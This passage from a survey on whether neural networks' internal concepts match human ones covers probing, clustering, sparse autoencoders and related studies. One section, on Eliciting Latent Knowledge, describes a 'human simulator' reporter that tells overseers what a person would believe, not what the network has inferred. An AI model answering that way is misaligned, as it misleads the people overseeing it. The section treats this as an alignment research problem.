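where D_X and D_Y are the rescaled lengths and τ now sets how strict the comparison is. Agreement weakened as they made τ smaller, and its increase with capability flattened. Some of this was inevitable. If two lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 at τ = 1 but for less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01, which You and colleagues call the moderate setting. Still, both studies find that models agree better about which things belong near each other than about distances. That is a problem for methods that infer an ontology's structure from distances between concept vectors, as Keser and colleagues do, because the distances may be specific to one model.

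Barez and colleagues consider the evidence stronger that different models converge on similar algorithms and computational patterns than that they converge on similar representations. Models could therefore use the same method but encode its variables differently, and a probe or edit developed for one model might not work on another.

### From models to people

These measurements compare models with each other, not with people. Models can agree because the structure of the world makes certain concepts useful, but also because they have similar training data, designs and objectives. If every harbour in the training photographs had an orange crane, ten independently trained networks might all use the crane to recognise working boats.

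Image classifiers can agree on patterns that people don't use. A change to a photograph that is too small for people to notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer, and the same change often fools separately trained classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this happens because different classifiers learn some of the same predictive patterns. Pierucci and colleagues make the general point that two systems could converge on a distinction that has no adequate description in human terms. They also mention the more optimistic Universal Representation Hypothesis, which holds that features shared between networks are especially likely to match activity in human brains. This hypothesis has to be tested on people's responses, because comparing more models with each other can't settle it.

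A model and a person could agree on which things are similar and still sort them into different categories. Both could place *Marta* near other trawlers, for example, but disagree about which boats count as fishing boats. Categories also differ between human languages. Russian requires speakers to distinguish lighter from darker blue where English has one word, and English and Korean divide up motion differently. A network could therefore match the categories of one language better than those of another.

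A simpler reason to expect language models to learn human-like concepts is that they are trained mostly on text people wrote. The categories those people used help a model predict the text. The WordNet directions in language models' vocabularies fit this argument. But the argument only supports a match with what people write, which may differ from how people think and from how the model computes. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku can write out the schoolbook method of addition but add numbers in a different way.

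Further training can also weaken the influence of human text. Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela, who first trained agents to communicate in human language and then rewarded them only for succeeding at a task. The agents could still use each other's messages, but the messages drifted away from ordinary language unless the researchers added constraints. The experiment doesn't show how far the concepts inside today's large models have drifted.

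### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines have different concepts. They expect the differences to remain because people cannot reason about the tiny changes that fool classifiers. They also expect the differences to grow as machines surpass people at more tasks. They propose inventing words for machine concepts. If a neuron is called a "sentiment neuron", researchers are encouraged to assume that it detects what people mean by sentiment, and using a new word would remind them to check.

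One objection is that a long description in ordinary language could replace a new word. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may always exist, but they argue that a short word makes a concept usable, as "house" lets us form "houseboat" without repeating a definition. Their case is therefore mostly about convenience and avoiding false assumptions, and an ontology could address it by adding a defined term, as with "mine" in Othello.

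They demonstrated the idea with Google's Gemma by adding a new word to its vocabulary and training only that word's vector, so that prompts containing the word produced preferred answers.

Two of the new words conveyed human concepts to the model. One was for meeting a requested minimum length. With ordinary instructions, Gemma never reached the minimums of several hundred words on the test prompts, but with the new word it reached them much more often. The other word was for variety. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9 without this word, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so its expected chance of having found the right number was only about 20% even after 100 guesses, compared with 69% after ten random guesses. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

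These results show that a trained word can control a model, but length and variety already have English names. Only the last experiment tried to give people a word for one of the model's own concepts. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word for whatever made it score them highly. When they used the word to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. The difference is modest, and a comparison with the word's opposite doesn't show that the word means anything other than the English "good". The experiment also didn't test whether people could learn the concept, as Schut and colleagues tried to do with the four grandmasters.

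*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a new word that made a version of Gemma answer in a single sentence. When asked for synonyms of this word, the model listed "lack" among others. The paper calls "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has a causal effect on the model but whose connection to the concept is not intuitive to people. The experiment was informal, but if such cases are common, a model can give an ordinary English word an association that it doesn't have for English speakers. A matching label would then be weak evidence of a matching concept.

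### Compressing categories

Shani and colleagues compared human and machine categories quantitatively in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025). The human categories came from classic psychological experiments on groups such as birds and furniture. For the models, they grouped the same words by clustering their vectors. They then scored each set of categories by

L = I(X; C) + β × D.

I(X; C) is the information, in bits, that an item's category retains about which item it is. D is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category, and β is the weight on D. Sorting eight boats into two groups of four retains 1 bit, while sorting them into four pairs retains 2 bits but usually brings each boat closer to the centre of its group. A low L means the categories are simple for the amount of detail they lose.

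The models' clusters matched the broad human categories well above chance. They reflected finer distinctions less well, such as people's judgement that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The clusters also had lower values of L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues concluded from this that models favour compression while people keep more nuance.

The lower L is weaker evidence than the other results. Standard clustering methods search for groups with a small D, so they will nearly always beat human categories when both are measured with the model's own vectors. People also didn't form categories such as "bird" to minimise distances between those vectors. The poor fit with typicality doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that a network can share an ontology's categories while arranging their members differently. Comparing a network with most ontologies wouldn't reveal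 this difference, because an axiom such as "every penguin is a bird" doesn't specify how typical penguins are.

### Distinctions without a human counterpart

Pierucci and colleagues consider a stronger possibility, that a model may use what they call xeno-representations, distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. In their formal argument, Z is the set of a network's possible internal states, and each property of these states corresponds to the subset of states that have it. If Z is infinite, Cantor's theorem implies that it has uncountably many subsets. But people can write only countably many finite descriptions, so some properties have no finite description.

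Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so Z is finite. If Z has N states, there are 2^N properties. Ten neurons that are each on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and 2^1,024 properties, or about 10³⁰⁸. An alphabet of 30 symbols allows only about 10¹⁴⁸ descriptions of 100 characters, so almost all the properties need longer descriptions, even for this tiny network.

The argument shows that very many distinctions are possible. As Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show which ones a trained network uses. A panel of ten light switches has exactly as many states and properties as the ten neurons, and nobody would conclude that it has alien concepts. The infinite version is even less relevant, because any distinction that a real network computes can be finitely described by the network's weights and the rule for running it. That description may be far too long for a person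 to understand, so the relevant question is whether networks use distinctions that have no *short* description.

To look for them, Pierucci and colleagues propose finding structures that recur across contexts and change the output when edited, but whose proposed descriptions are all poor or unstable. One of their hypothetical examples is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch in a computer program. "An expectation that is later revised" roughly covers these cases, but the model might be tracking something more exact.

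It would be hard to show that a feature has no human counterpart, since people may fail to describe it only because they haven't found the right words. A feature without a counterpart could also gain one later. If people learned the concept from examples and could communicate it, it would become a human concept by Freiesleben's definition. But Pierucci and colleagues are right that existing research can't show how rare features without human counterparts are, because most methods start with human labels.

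Some methods partially measure how much of its internal activity a model can put into words. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used the Jacobian lens to find patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these patterns J-space, and it makes up only a specific part of the model's internal activity. Natural Language Autoencoders translate activations into text and then try to reconstruct the activations from that text. The quality of the reconstruction indicates how much information the text preserved.

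Neither method directly measures how much of a model's activity matches human concepts. Activity outside J-space may represent something familiar that the model doesn't normally report, such as a word's position in its sentence, while activity inside it may promote the word "lack" for reasons no English speaker would guess. A text that supports a good reconstruction could also encode information in odd wording, just as the scores in a concept bottleneck encoded information about the smoke in their second decimal place.

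### Translating between two accurate models

If a network has an accurate model of the world in its own terms, someone who wants to question it in human terms needs a translation. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu call this problem ontology identification in their report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021).

In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show, and people want to know whether the diamond is really there, even if a thief has put a picture of it in front of the lens. They therefore train a "reporter", which takes the network's activations and answers questions about the vault. Since the training labels come from people, two quite different reporters can get every training question right:

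- A direct translator finds what the network has inferred about the diamond and puts that into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as the answer.

The direct translator and the simulator agree whenever people judge correctly. When the thief's picture fools everyone, the direct translator's answer is "no" and the simulator's is "yes", but people cannot supply the correct label.

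Accuracy doesn't solve this. Write h for the hidden facts in a person's model, such as "the diamond is on its stand", and z for the hidden variables in the network's, which might describe only atoms. Both models can assign the same probability to every video:

Σ_h P(video | h) P(h) = Σ_z P(video | z) P(z).

The equation constrains only the totals, so it doesn't determine which values of z correspond to which values of h. Some values of z may have no clear counterpart. For example, if someone replaced a few of the diamond's atoms at a time, the network could track every atom, while people might disagree about whether the result was still the same diamond. A translation also has to start from some part of the network, and there may be several possible starting points if different layers form different categories.

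The further apart the two ontologies are, the more complicated a direct translator may have to be, so training could favour the simulator if that is easier to learn. If "diamond" is a natural abstraction with the properties in Wentworth and Lorell's proof, the network's variables must contain the information that a translator needs. But the proof doesn't ensure that training on human labels will find it.

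The mapping networks of de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite are simple reporters in this sense. When people supply the labels, a probe with perfect accuracy may have learned which boats people call fishing boats, including any they mislabel.

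## Inducing categories by clustering a network's activations

A probe trained on people's labels can only test for the categories in those labels. Suppose people label photographs of boats "fishing boat" or "ferry", while the network mainly separates boats with their lights on from boats with their lights off. The probe's score, high or low, will never reveal that distinction. A researcher might find it by clustering the activations without supplying any categories.

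If one of these groups contains almost only fishing boats, it is also stronger evidence than a good probe score. Training a probe searches thousands of activations for any combination that fits the labels, however faint. Clustering doesn't use labels, so it can separate out the fishing boats only if the difference is already prominent in the activations.

In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) describe such a test as having high specificity but low power. Finding a familiar category is good evidence that the network distinguishes it, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the network doesn't, because the network may encode it less prominently. They call the categories they find a latent ontology, although it has no axioms.

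### Splitting a yes-or-no answer into classes

Plain clustering tends to find whatever varies most in the activations, which in a language model is often the identity of the word. Michael and colleagues developed latent subclass learning to direct the search towards a subject without listing its categories. They train a probe on a yes-or-no question, and it can answer "yes" only by assigning the input to one of N unnamed classes. One question was whether a noun phrase names a particular person, place, date or other entity. The training labels didn't include the type of entity.

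An ordinary linear probe computes P(yes | x) = σ(w · x), where x is the vector for the phrase, w is a list of learned weights and σ again turns the score into a probability. Latent subclass learning uses N lists of weights, which give N scores called logits, and combines them:

P(yes | x) = σ(log Σᵢ exp(Wᵢ · x)).

This equals S/(1 + S), where S is the sum of the exponentials. If three classes have logits 2, −1 and 0, then S is 7.39 + 0.37 + 1 = 8.76, and the probability that the phrase names an entity is 8.76/9.76, or about 0.90. If it does, each class's probability is its share of S, here 84%, 4% and 11%, so the phrase belongs mostly to the first class. One high logit is enough for a "yes", so the probe can use one class for people and another for dates.

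It is also free to put every input into the first class. Michael and colleagues therefore added two terms to the training loss. Let C(x) be the class probabilities for input x, and let H be their entropy, which is 0 if one class has all the probability and log N if all N classes are equally likely.

- The batch term is log N − H(average of C(x) over a batch of inputs). It falls when the batch as a whole uses more classes more evenly.
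- The instance term is the average of H(C(x)). It falls when the probe assigns each input to a class with more certainty.

In the example, H is 0.52 and log N is 1.10. If every input had these same probabilities, the batch term would be 0.57 and the instance term 0.52. If each input were assigned to one class with probability 1, and each class received a third of the inputs, both terms would be 0.

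Michael and colleagues tested the terms on BERT-large, a 24-layer version of BERT, with 32 classes, and compared the classes with human-labelled entity types. For each entity, precision is the share of entities in its class that have the same type, and recall is the share of entities of its type that are in its class. F1 combines average precision and average recall. In the table, the effective number of classes is lower when a few classes contain most of the entities, and uncertainty is the number of classes over which the probe spreads its probability for a typical input.

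| Probe | Precision | Recall | F1 | Effective classes | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one class | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neither term | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 2.85 | 1.45 |
| Batch term only | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 4.78 | 31.23 |
| Instance term only | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both terms | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 7.00 | 1.10 |
| Trained on the entity types | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 8.58 | 1.88 |

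The probe satisfied the batch term alone by spreading each phrase over nearly all 32 classes, and with the instance term alone it put every phrase into one class. With both terms, it reached an F1 of 0.48, well above the score for a single class but far below the 0.87 that a probe reached with the types as labels.

The search was not completely independent of those types. In these trials, Michael and colleagues chose the weights of the two terms by F1 against people's labels, then used a weight of 1.5 for both in the main experiments. Tuning only two numbers leaves little room for fitting the labels, but a researcher without any labels would have to choose the weights in some other way.

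### People, dates and small numbers

The main experiments compared BERT-large with ELMo. Both scored 0.50 on entity types but did well on different ones. For people, ELMo's classes had an F1 of 0.81 and BERT's only 0.48, because BERT's classes tended to combine people with countries, cities and nationalities. For dates, BERT scored 0.70 and ELMo 0.38. BERT's word vectors before it processes context scored 0.26 overall, barely more than a single class would score, so the distinctions come mostly from how the model processes context.

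In both models, the induced classes also separate small cardinal numbers, up to about seven, from larger ones, a distinction the human labels lack. They group small cardinals such as "three" with ordinals such as "third", which the human labels keep separate.

A probe trained with labels can recover entity types from BERT quite well, so it would be wrong to conclude that BERT has no concept of a person. The difference between people and places is decodable, but it isn't one of the main divisions that this task brings out. Michael and colleagues suggest that people may be harder to group because BERT splits rare words, including many names, into pieces.

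They also applied the method to semantic roles, which describe what each phrase contributes to an event. In "the crew sold the boat", PropBank, a standard scheme for labelling roles, labels the crew ARG0 (the seller) and the boat ARG1 (the thing sold). People's labels amounted to 8.73 effective classes, compared with 18.70 for the classes induced from BERT and 22.35 for those from ELMo. Recall for ARG0 in BERT was only 0.17, so phrases with this role were scattered over many classes. Michael and colleagues conclude that the models divide roles more finely than PropBank does. This is plausible, since a numbered role means something different for each verb.

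The batch term rewards the probe for using more classes, but it doesn't determine the number alone. With the same settings, BERT's context-free vectors gave only 2.81 effective classes for roles. ARG0's precision of just 0.52 is a more serious problem. About half of the phrases that shared a class with a typical ARG0 phrase had some other role, so many of the induced classes cut across PropBank's roles instead of subdividing them.

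### Clustering words without a task

The yes-or-no question influences which categories this method can find. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) therefore clustered BERT's vectors directly, without such a question. They ran 250,000 sentences from news articles through a 12-layer BERT and kept the vectors for about 210,000 word occurrences. Each occurrence began as its own cluster. The program then repeatedly merged the two clusters whose merger least increased the total squared distance between items and the centres of their clusters, until 1,000 clusters remained. For example, if three words had the values 1, 2 and 6 on a single activation, it would merge 1 and 2 first, because that would add 0.5 to the total, while merging 2 and 6 would add 8.

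Three annotators examined a random sample of 279 clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from. They found a meaningful relation in 243 clusters (87.1%) and none in the remaining 36. Their agreement was substantial, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures would be more informative alongside the same annotators' judgments of random word lists, because people are good at finding something that the words in a list have in common.

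Many of the clusters were finer than the categories in linguists' lists. One contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and the cluster closest to it contained those used for sums of money. Both are classed as "cardinal number" in a standard list of parts of speech. Other clusters separated football players from baseball players, or land animals from sea and flying animals. Since the program merges clusters step by step, it also produces a hierarchy. The annotators judged that 142 of 187 pairs of neighbouring clusters (75.9%) would form a meaningful larger group.

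Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, automated the comparison with human categories and extended it to seven models. They counted a cluster as matched if at least 90% of its words shared a label from a large set that included parts of speech, WordNet categories, word endings and capitalization. Averaged over the layers, the share of matched clusters ranged from 43.6% in XLNet to 72.4% in XLM-RoBERTa, and was 47.2% in case-sensitive BERT.

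The highest figure partly reflects similar spelling, because the collection also counted any shared string of letters as a human-defined concept, even a meaningless one such as "ome". A model can therefore match many "human concepts" by grouping words by spelling. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, matched many letter strings, which Sajjad and colleagues attribute to its cutting words into many small pieces.

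Most of the unmatched clusters also grouped words in ways people would recognize. One mixed the names of countries with the related adjectives, and another contained several forms of verbs with similar meanings. When Sajjad and colleagues merged the fine labels into coarser ones, such as a single label for all verb forms, the matches rose to 55.3% in XLNet and 81.0% in XLM-RoBERTa. Dalvi and colleagues' annotators, who could invent labels, named all but about one cluster in eight. The two studies used different data and layers, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable, but together they suggest that a match usually failed because the list of labels lacked a familiar distinction.

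Dalvi and colleagues also tried to show that the finer categories are useful for studying neurons. They found that 19 neurons were enough to detect a cluster of Muslim names, compared with 74 for the general category of persons. But people had assigned the labels for persons, while a classifier working on BERT's vectors had assigned most of the labels for the names. Labels computed from BERT's activations are easier to recover from a few of those activations.

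These studies are now mainly of historical interest. Their percentages describe models from about 2018 to 2020, which were far smaller than current language models and mostly learned to fill in hidden words. None of the researchers edited the clusters or latent subclasses and observed the output, so the studies don't show that a model uses these categories.

### Extracting a hierarchy

An ontology also needs relations, and the method of Keser and colleagues extracts one of them, "is a kind of", from CLIP. People first supply the most specific concepts, such as cat, dog and car. The procedure then has three steps:

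1. Run a short text for each concept, such as "a photo of a cat", through CLIP and record the vector.
2. Repeatedly merge the closest vectors or groups of vectors. The average of a group's vectors represents its parent concept.
3. Collect possible names for the parent from ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday concepts, and choose the one whose own CLIP vector is closest to the average.

Only the grouping in step 2 comes entirely from the network. Step 2 always produces a tree, even from random vectors, and step 3 always produces a name, even if nothing on the list fits. The candidate names include anything that ConceptNet links to a member of the group as a more general kind, part, property or material, so a parent in the tree is not necessarily a superclass. In the tree from one of the smaller CLIP models, the first test was whether an object was a "vehicle" and the next was whether it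 was "meat".

To evaluate the trees, Keser and colleagues used them to classify photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. At each branch, a photograph went to the child whose vector was closest to its own. With the largest model, this classified 92% of the photographs correctly, against 95% when they compared each photograph directly with the ten class names. The tree therefore fits this model's image vectors fairly well. But for the smaller model, accuracy was only 46% when the texts in step 1 were bare class names, and 67% when they began with "a photo of a". Because the wording of the prompt makes this much difference, the ontology partly describes the prompt as well as the model. Keser and colleagues also did not cross-validate their settings, and they present the results as a guide for further work.

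They then tested whether CLIP's representations agreed with an existing hierarchy of the same ten classes. They took names for the parent categories from WordNet or GPT-4 and added them to the text for each class, so that "cat" might become "animal, pet, cat". If the representations agreed with the hierarchy, photographs of cats should still be close to the longer text. But the largest model's accuracy fell from 95% to 52% with WordNet's names and to 54% with GPT-4's. CLIP misclassified most of the photographs in classes whose parents had technical names, such as "non-mammalian vertebrate".

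Keser and colleagues take this as a sign that CLIP's knowledge is inconsistent with or lacks parts of these hierarchies. A simpler explanation is that CLIP learned from image captions, which rarely contain phrases like "non-mammalian vertebrate, frog", so the text's vector may move away from those of frog photographs even if CLIP groups frogs exactly as a zoologist would. Accuracy was 92% with the parents from the extracted tree, but this is a weak control because step 3 had chosen those names for their closeness to the classes. A better control would keep WordNet's tree and replace its technical terms with everyday ones.

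### An ontology from edited photographs

All the methods above need access to a network's internal vectors. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, build an ontology for image classifiers that they can only query, as with many commercial systems. For each photograph, a multimodal language model proposes concepts, such as eye, beak, feathers and macaw. A second model outlines each concept in the picture, and a third paints over the outlined area with plausible background. If f(x) is the classifier's confidence in its original answer for photograph x, and x′ is the photograph without the concept, the concept's contribution is

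s = f(x) − f(x′).

If confidence in "macaw" falls from 0.90 to 0.30 after the program removes the feathers, the feathers contribute 0.60.

The program stores the results for all photographs as a graph in OWL, with nodes for classes, images, concepts and individual edits. A language model can query the graph and write a summary of what the classifier relies on for a class. In tests on 15,380 photographs with ResNet50, a common image classifier, removing a proposed concept reduced confidence by 47% on average, and removing the most important one in each photograph reduced it by 94%. The corresponding reductions for a competing method that uses the network's activations were 44% and 84%.

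These results show that something in the input affects the output, which clustering BERT's vectors could not show. If painting over the orange crane lowers the harbour network's confidence in "working boat", the crane matters for that photograph. But the edits change areas of a photograph, and the concepts are only names for those areas. For the class "macaw", the summary listed parrot, avian, tropical bird and macaw among the most important concepts, and beak and eye among the least important. The first four presumably all refer to the whole bird. If their outlines are the same, so are the edits, and the measurements can't show which of the four concepts the classifier uses, if any. Removing the whole bird will nearly always affect the output more than removing an eye. Removing random areas of the same size would show how much of the effect is due to size alone.

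Removing one concept at a time can also miss concepts that duplicate each other. For example, a traffic-signal network might output On if it detects either a top signal or a bottom signal. When both are on, removing either one doesn't change the output, so both would have a contribution of zero.

Even a perfect set of input edits would show only how the classifier behaves. The two train networks described earlier both classify every drawing correctly, but one has a separate variable for long freight trains and the other has a single variable for the type of train. They give the same output for any drawing of a valid train, edited or not, so this method would produce the same ontology for both. Telling them apart requires editing their activations.

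Russo and colleagues say that their ontology emerges from the measurements rather than being imposed from outside, which is true of the effect sizes. But the concepts come from a language model that is given the photograph and not the classifier's activations, and the graph's general structure comes from its designers. In description logic terms, nearly everything the method learns is in the ABox, as facts about particular photographs and edits. Russo and colleagues also ran a reasoner to check the graph for contradictions. This tests whether, for example, each edit is linked to an image and a concept, but it doesn't test any claim about how the classifier's concepts are related.

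They also asked four language models and 30 people to rate summaries for five classes from 1 to 5. People gave an average of 4.70 to summaries based on the ontology and 4.55 to summaries based on the same measurements presented as plain text. The difference is small, and the ratings measured how well the explanations fitted a set of images, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

### What people still decide

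Inducing categories by clustering doesn't require a human-written list of categories, but people still make several other decisions. Three of these directly affect the categories: the number of clusters, the measure of distance and the names.

Sajjad and colleagues tried two standard ways of choosing the number of clusters. The first was to add clusters until more of them brought little improvement, but the improvement never levelled off. The second was to compare each item's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the next closest, and this pointed to just 10 clusters. They settled on 1,000 by inspection, as a compromise between a few huge clusters and many tiny ones. Their main results were similar with 600, which makes the trends between layers more credible. But since the two methods didn't agree on a number, it is hard to maintain that BERT has a definite number of concepts.

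The number of clusters also affects how well they seem to match human categories. If half of all words are nouns, a quarter of random pairs will consist entirely of nouns, but only about 1% of random groups of ten will contain at least nine nouns. Dividing the words into many very small clusters will therefore produce many matches by chance.

Clustering depends on the distances between activations, which a network's behaviour doesn't determine. For example, if two units have activations (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1) for three photographs, the first and third photographs are closest, so a clustering program merges them. If we multiply the second unit's activations by 5 and divide the next layer's weights for that unit by 5, the network gives the same outputs. But the third photograph is now at (0, 5), so the program merges the first and second instead. Latent subclass learning is less sensitive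 to this, because its probe can learn weights that compensate for the scale. For clustering, it would help to check which groups remain after such changes, or to use a scale that reflects how strongly each activation affects the output.

Naming clusters can then introduce the assumptions that induction was meant to avoid. One of BERT's clusters contained "Moms", "Granny", "Aunt", "Maid", "Nanny" and "housekeeper", and Dalvi and colleagues named it "feminine roles". It also contained "housekeeping" from a sentence that praised welfare staff for their "good housekeeping", which they took as a sign that BERT associates the word with women. But the word would fit equally well if the cluster were named "family and household", which doesn't refer to gender. One could decide between the names, and so judge whether the cluster is evidence of bias, by checking whether it also contains "Dad", "Uncle"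 and "butler".

*ConceptX* (2022) describes a tool that labels clusters automatically where existing linguistic categories fit and leaves the rest to human annotators. This saves work, but it means a cluster gets a new name only if no existing category fits. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) also compares clusters with the classes of the task for which a model received further training, such as positive and negative reviews. A cluster that matches no part of speech may still match one of these. A good test of any name is to give people only the name and ask them to predict which new words will fall into the cluster. If they can't, the name describes the examples used to choose it but not the category.

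Clustering also assigns each item to a single group. Dalvi and colleagues' annotators could give a cluster several labels, such as "German", "football" and "first name", but a German footballer's name could still belong to only one cluster. If the network encodes nationality and sport separately, the algorithm must either group the names by one of the two or create a cluster for each combination. Sparse autoencoders avoid this restriction because they can describe one vector with several features.

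## Inducing features with sparse autoencoders

By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were applying sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters. They wanted an alternative to single neurons as units of analysis, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network encodes more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with the others. The autoencoder searches for those directions without labels.

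Let x be the vector of activations in one layer. The first part of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes an activation for every feature in the dictionary:

z = ReLU(Wx + b),

where training sets W and b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Most entries of z are zero for any given input, so researchers call z a sparse code. The second part, the decoder, rebuilds the original vector from the active features:

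x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and c is a constant vector. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on feature activations, and λ determines how heavily it counts.

Suppose a layer of the harbour network has only two activations, and the dictionary has three features: nets, with direction (1, 0); lit windows, with direction (0, 1); and the orange crane, with direction (0.6, 0.8). For a photograph with activations (1.2, 1.6), the decoder can combine 1.2 of "nets" with 1.6 of "lit windows", or it can use 2 of "crane". Both reconstructions are exact, so only the penalty distinguishes them. It is 2.8λ for the first and 2λ for the second, so training favours the crane.

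Designers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve an activation and double its direction, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The penalty makes activations too small. For example, if the right value for a single feature is 1, the loss (1 − z)² + λz is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2, which is 0.9 for λ = 0.2. A newer design, the top-k autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

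### Naming a feature

Training produces directions without names. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the usual way to name these features automatically. A language model receives texts that strongly activate the feature and texts that don't, and proposes a concept that only the first group shares. A language model then marks which of a sample of other texts contain the concept, and researchers measure how well the marks agree with the feature's activations.

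A high score means only that the name predicts when the feature is active. To test whether the network uses the feature, Barez and colleagues recommend switching it off and on. Switching it off should remove the concept from the network's responses, switching it on should produce the concept, and neither edit should affect much else.

Pierucci and colleagues separate referring to an internal representation from interpreting it. People who write an ontology usually start with a word, but researchers can refer to a feature by its number in the autoencoder's dictionary. They can then record when the feature is active and edit it before anyone has a word for it.

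### Features in a protein model

Proteins are a good test because biologists have already labelled many of them. ESM-2 is a language model trained on protein sequences, with amino acids in place of words. Simon and Zou (*InterPLM*, 2024) studied its smallest version, which has six layers of 320 neurons. For each layer, they trained an autoencoder with 10,240 features. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins that experts annotate by hand. The concepts included binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains (sections of a protein with a particular role).

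A feature matched a concept if its F1 score for that concept was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons in any layer. The features covered 143 concepts and the neurons 15.

The first comparison exaggerates the difference, because each layer has 32 times as many features as neurons. About 25% of the features matched a concept, compared with 14% of the neurons. The number of concepts matched is more informative. A larger set of candidates also has more chances to match a concept by luck, but Simon and Zou's control makes this explanation unlikely. They shuffled the numbers within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and trained new autoencoders of the same size on the shuffled model. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept.

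One feature was active at just two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain in the test set, and never outside these domains. The domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature's recall per amino acid was only 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if a feature was active anywhere in it, which raised the recall to 1. This scoring is reasonable for locating domains, but it is lenient, because a feature can match a concept while responding to only a small piece of it.

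Fewer than 20% of the features across the layers matched anything in Swiss-Prot. To describe the others, Simon and Zou showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet proteins with different activation levels for each of 1,200 randomly chosen features, then had Claude use its descriptions to predict activations for new proteins. The median correlation with the real activations was 0.72, and the descriptions were about as accurate for features that fitted Swiss-Prot poorly as for the rest. One of the unmatched features responded to a hexapeptide beta helix, a structural motif that biologists had already named but Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate.

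Features that did match a concept sometimes exposed missing labels. Feature 939 responded to one position in a motif called the Nudix box. It was also highly active for a protein without that label in Swiss-Prot, although another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for it. Reviewers of *InterPLM* asked whether BLAST, a standard program for finding similar sequences, would have supplied the same label. If so, the example is still good evidence that the feature tracks the motif, but finding the missing label didn't require an autoencoder.

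Simon and Zou also edited a few features, three of which were active on the amino acid glycine where it occurs at every third position. Raising these features at a single glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Editing features for glycine in general changed the prediction only at the edited position. The model therefore treats the repeating pattern differently from the amino acid itself, at least in the short sequence they tested.

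Later studies support the claim that such features track real biology. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that ESM-2 combines generic features with features specific to a protein family. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared features with laboratory measurements of mutated proteins. Proteins tended to lose more function when a mutation silenced an annotated feature at more positions, although the autoencoders had not been trained on those measurements.

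### Known and unknown concepts

Outside biology, large evaluations have been less encouraging. Peng and colleagues summarise two. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that, on 113 yes-or-no tasks such as recognising the names of basketball players, classifiers given an autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers given the original activations of Gemma-2-9B. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts with a smaller Gemma model, and four simpler methods detected them better than the autoencoder did. Prompting and further training were also better at making the model include a given concept in its answers. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

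Peng and colleagues argue that these tests all start with a concept that someone has already specified. For such a task, a probe can use the activations directly, and an autoencoder's features can't contain more information about the input because the encoder computes them from those activations. An autoencoder has the advantage when nobody knows which concept to look for. For example, researchers can use its features to find out what predicts the number of clicks on a headline, or what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

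The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, reported a feature for prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into the DNA of bacteria. On *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, the feature picked them out cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or misplaced in others. Its average score was 0.636, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier based on the same model. The classifier is therefore the better choice for finding prophages, but the feature was learned without labels, which matters more in areas where few labels exist. For example, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, a leading database of short protein motifs contained only about 350 of them in 2025.

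The distinction is useful, but Peng and colleagues count a concept as "unknown" if the researcher merely couldn't have named it as the answer in advance. The concept itself may be familiar. For example, people know what surprise is, but a researcher may not know beforehand that it predicts clicks. Discovering such concepts therefore doesn't show that a network uses concepts people lack. It also doesn't show that the list of features is complete or that another autoencoder would produce the same list.

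### Splitting and absorption

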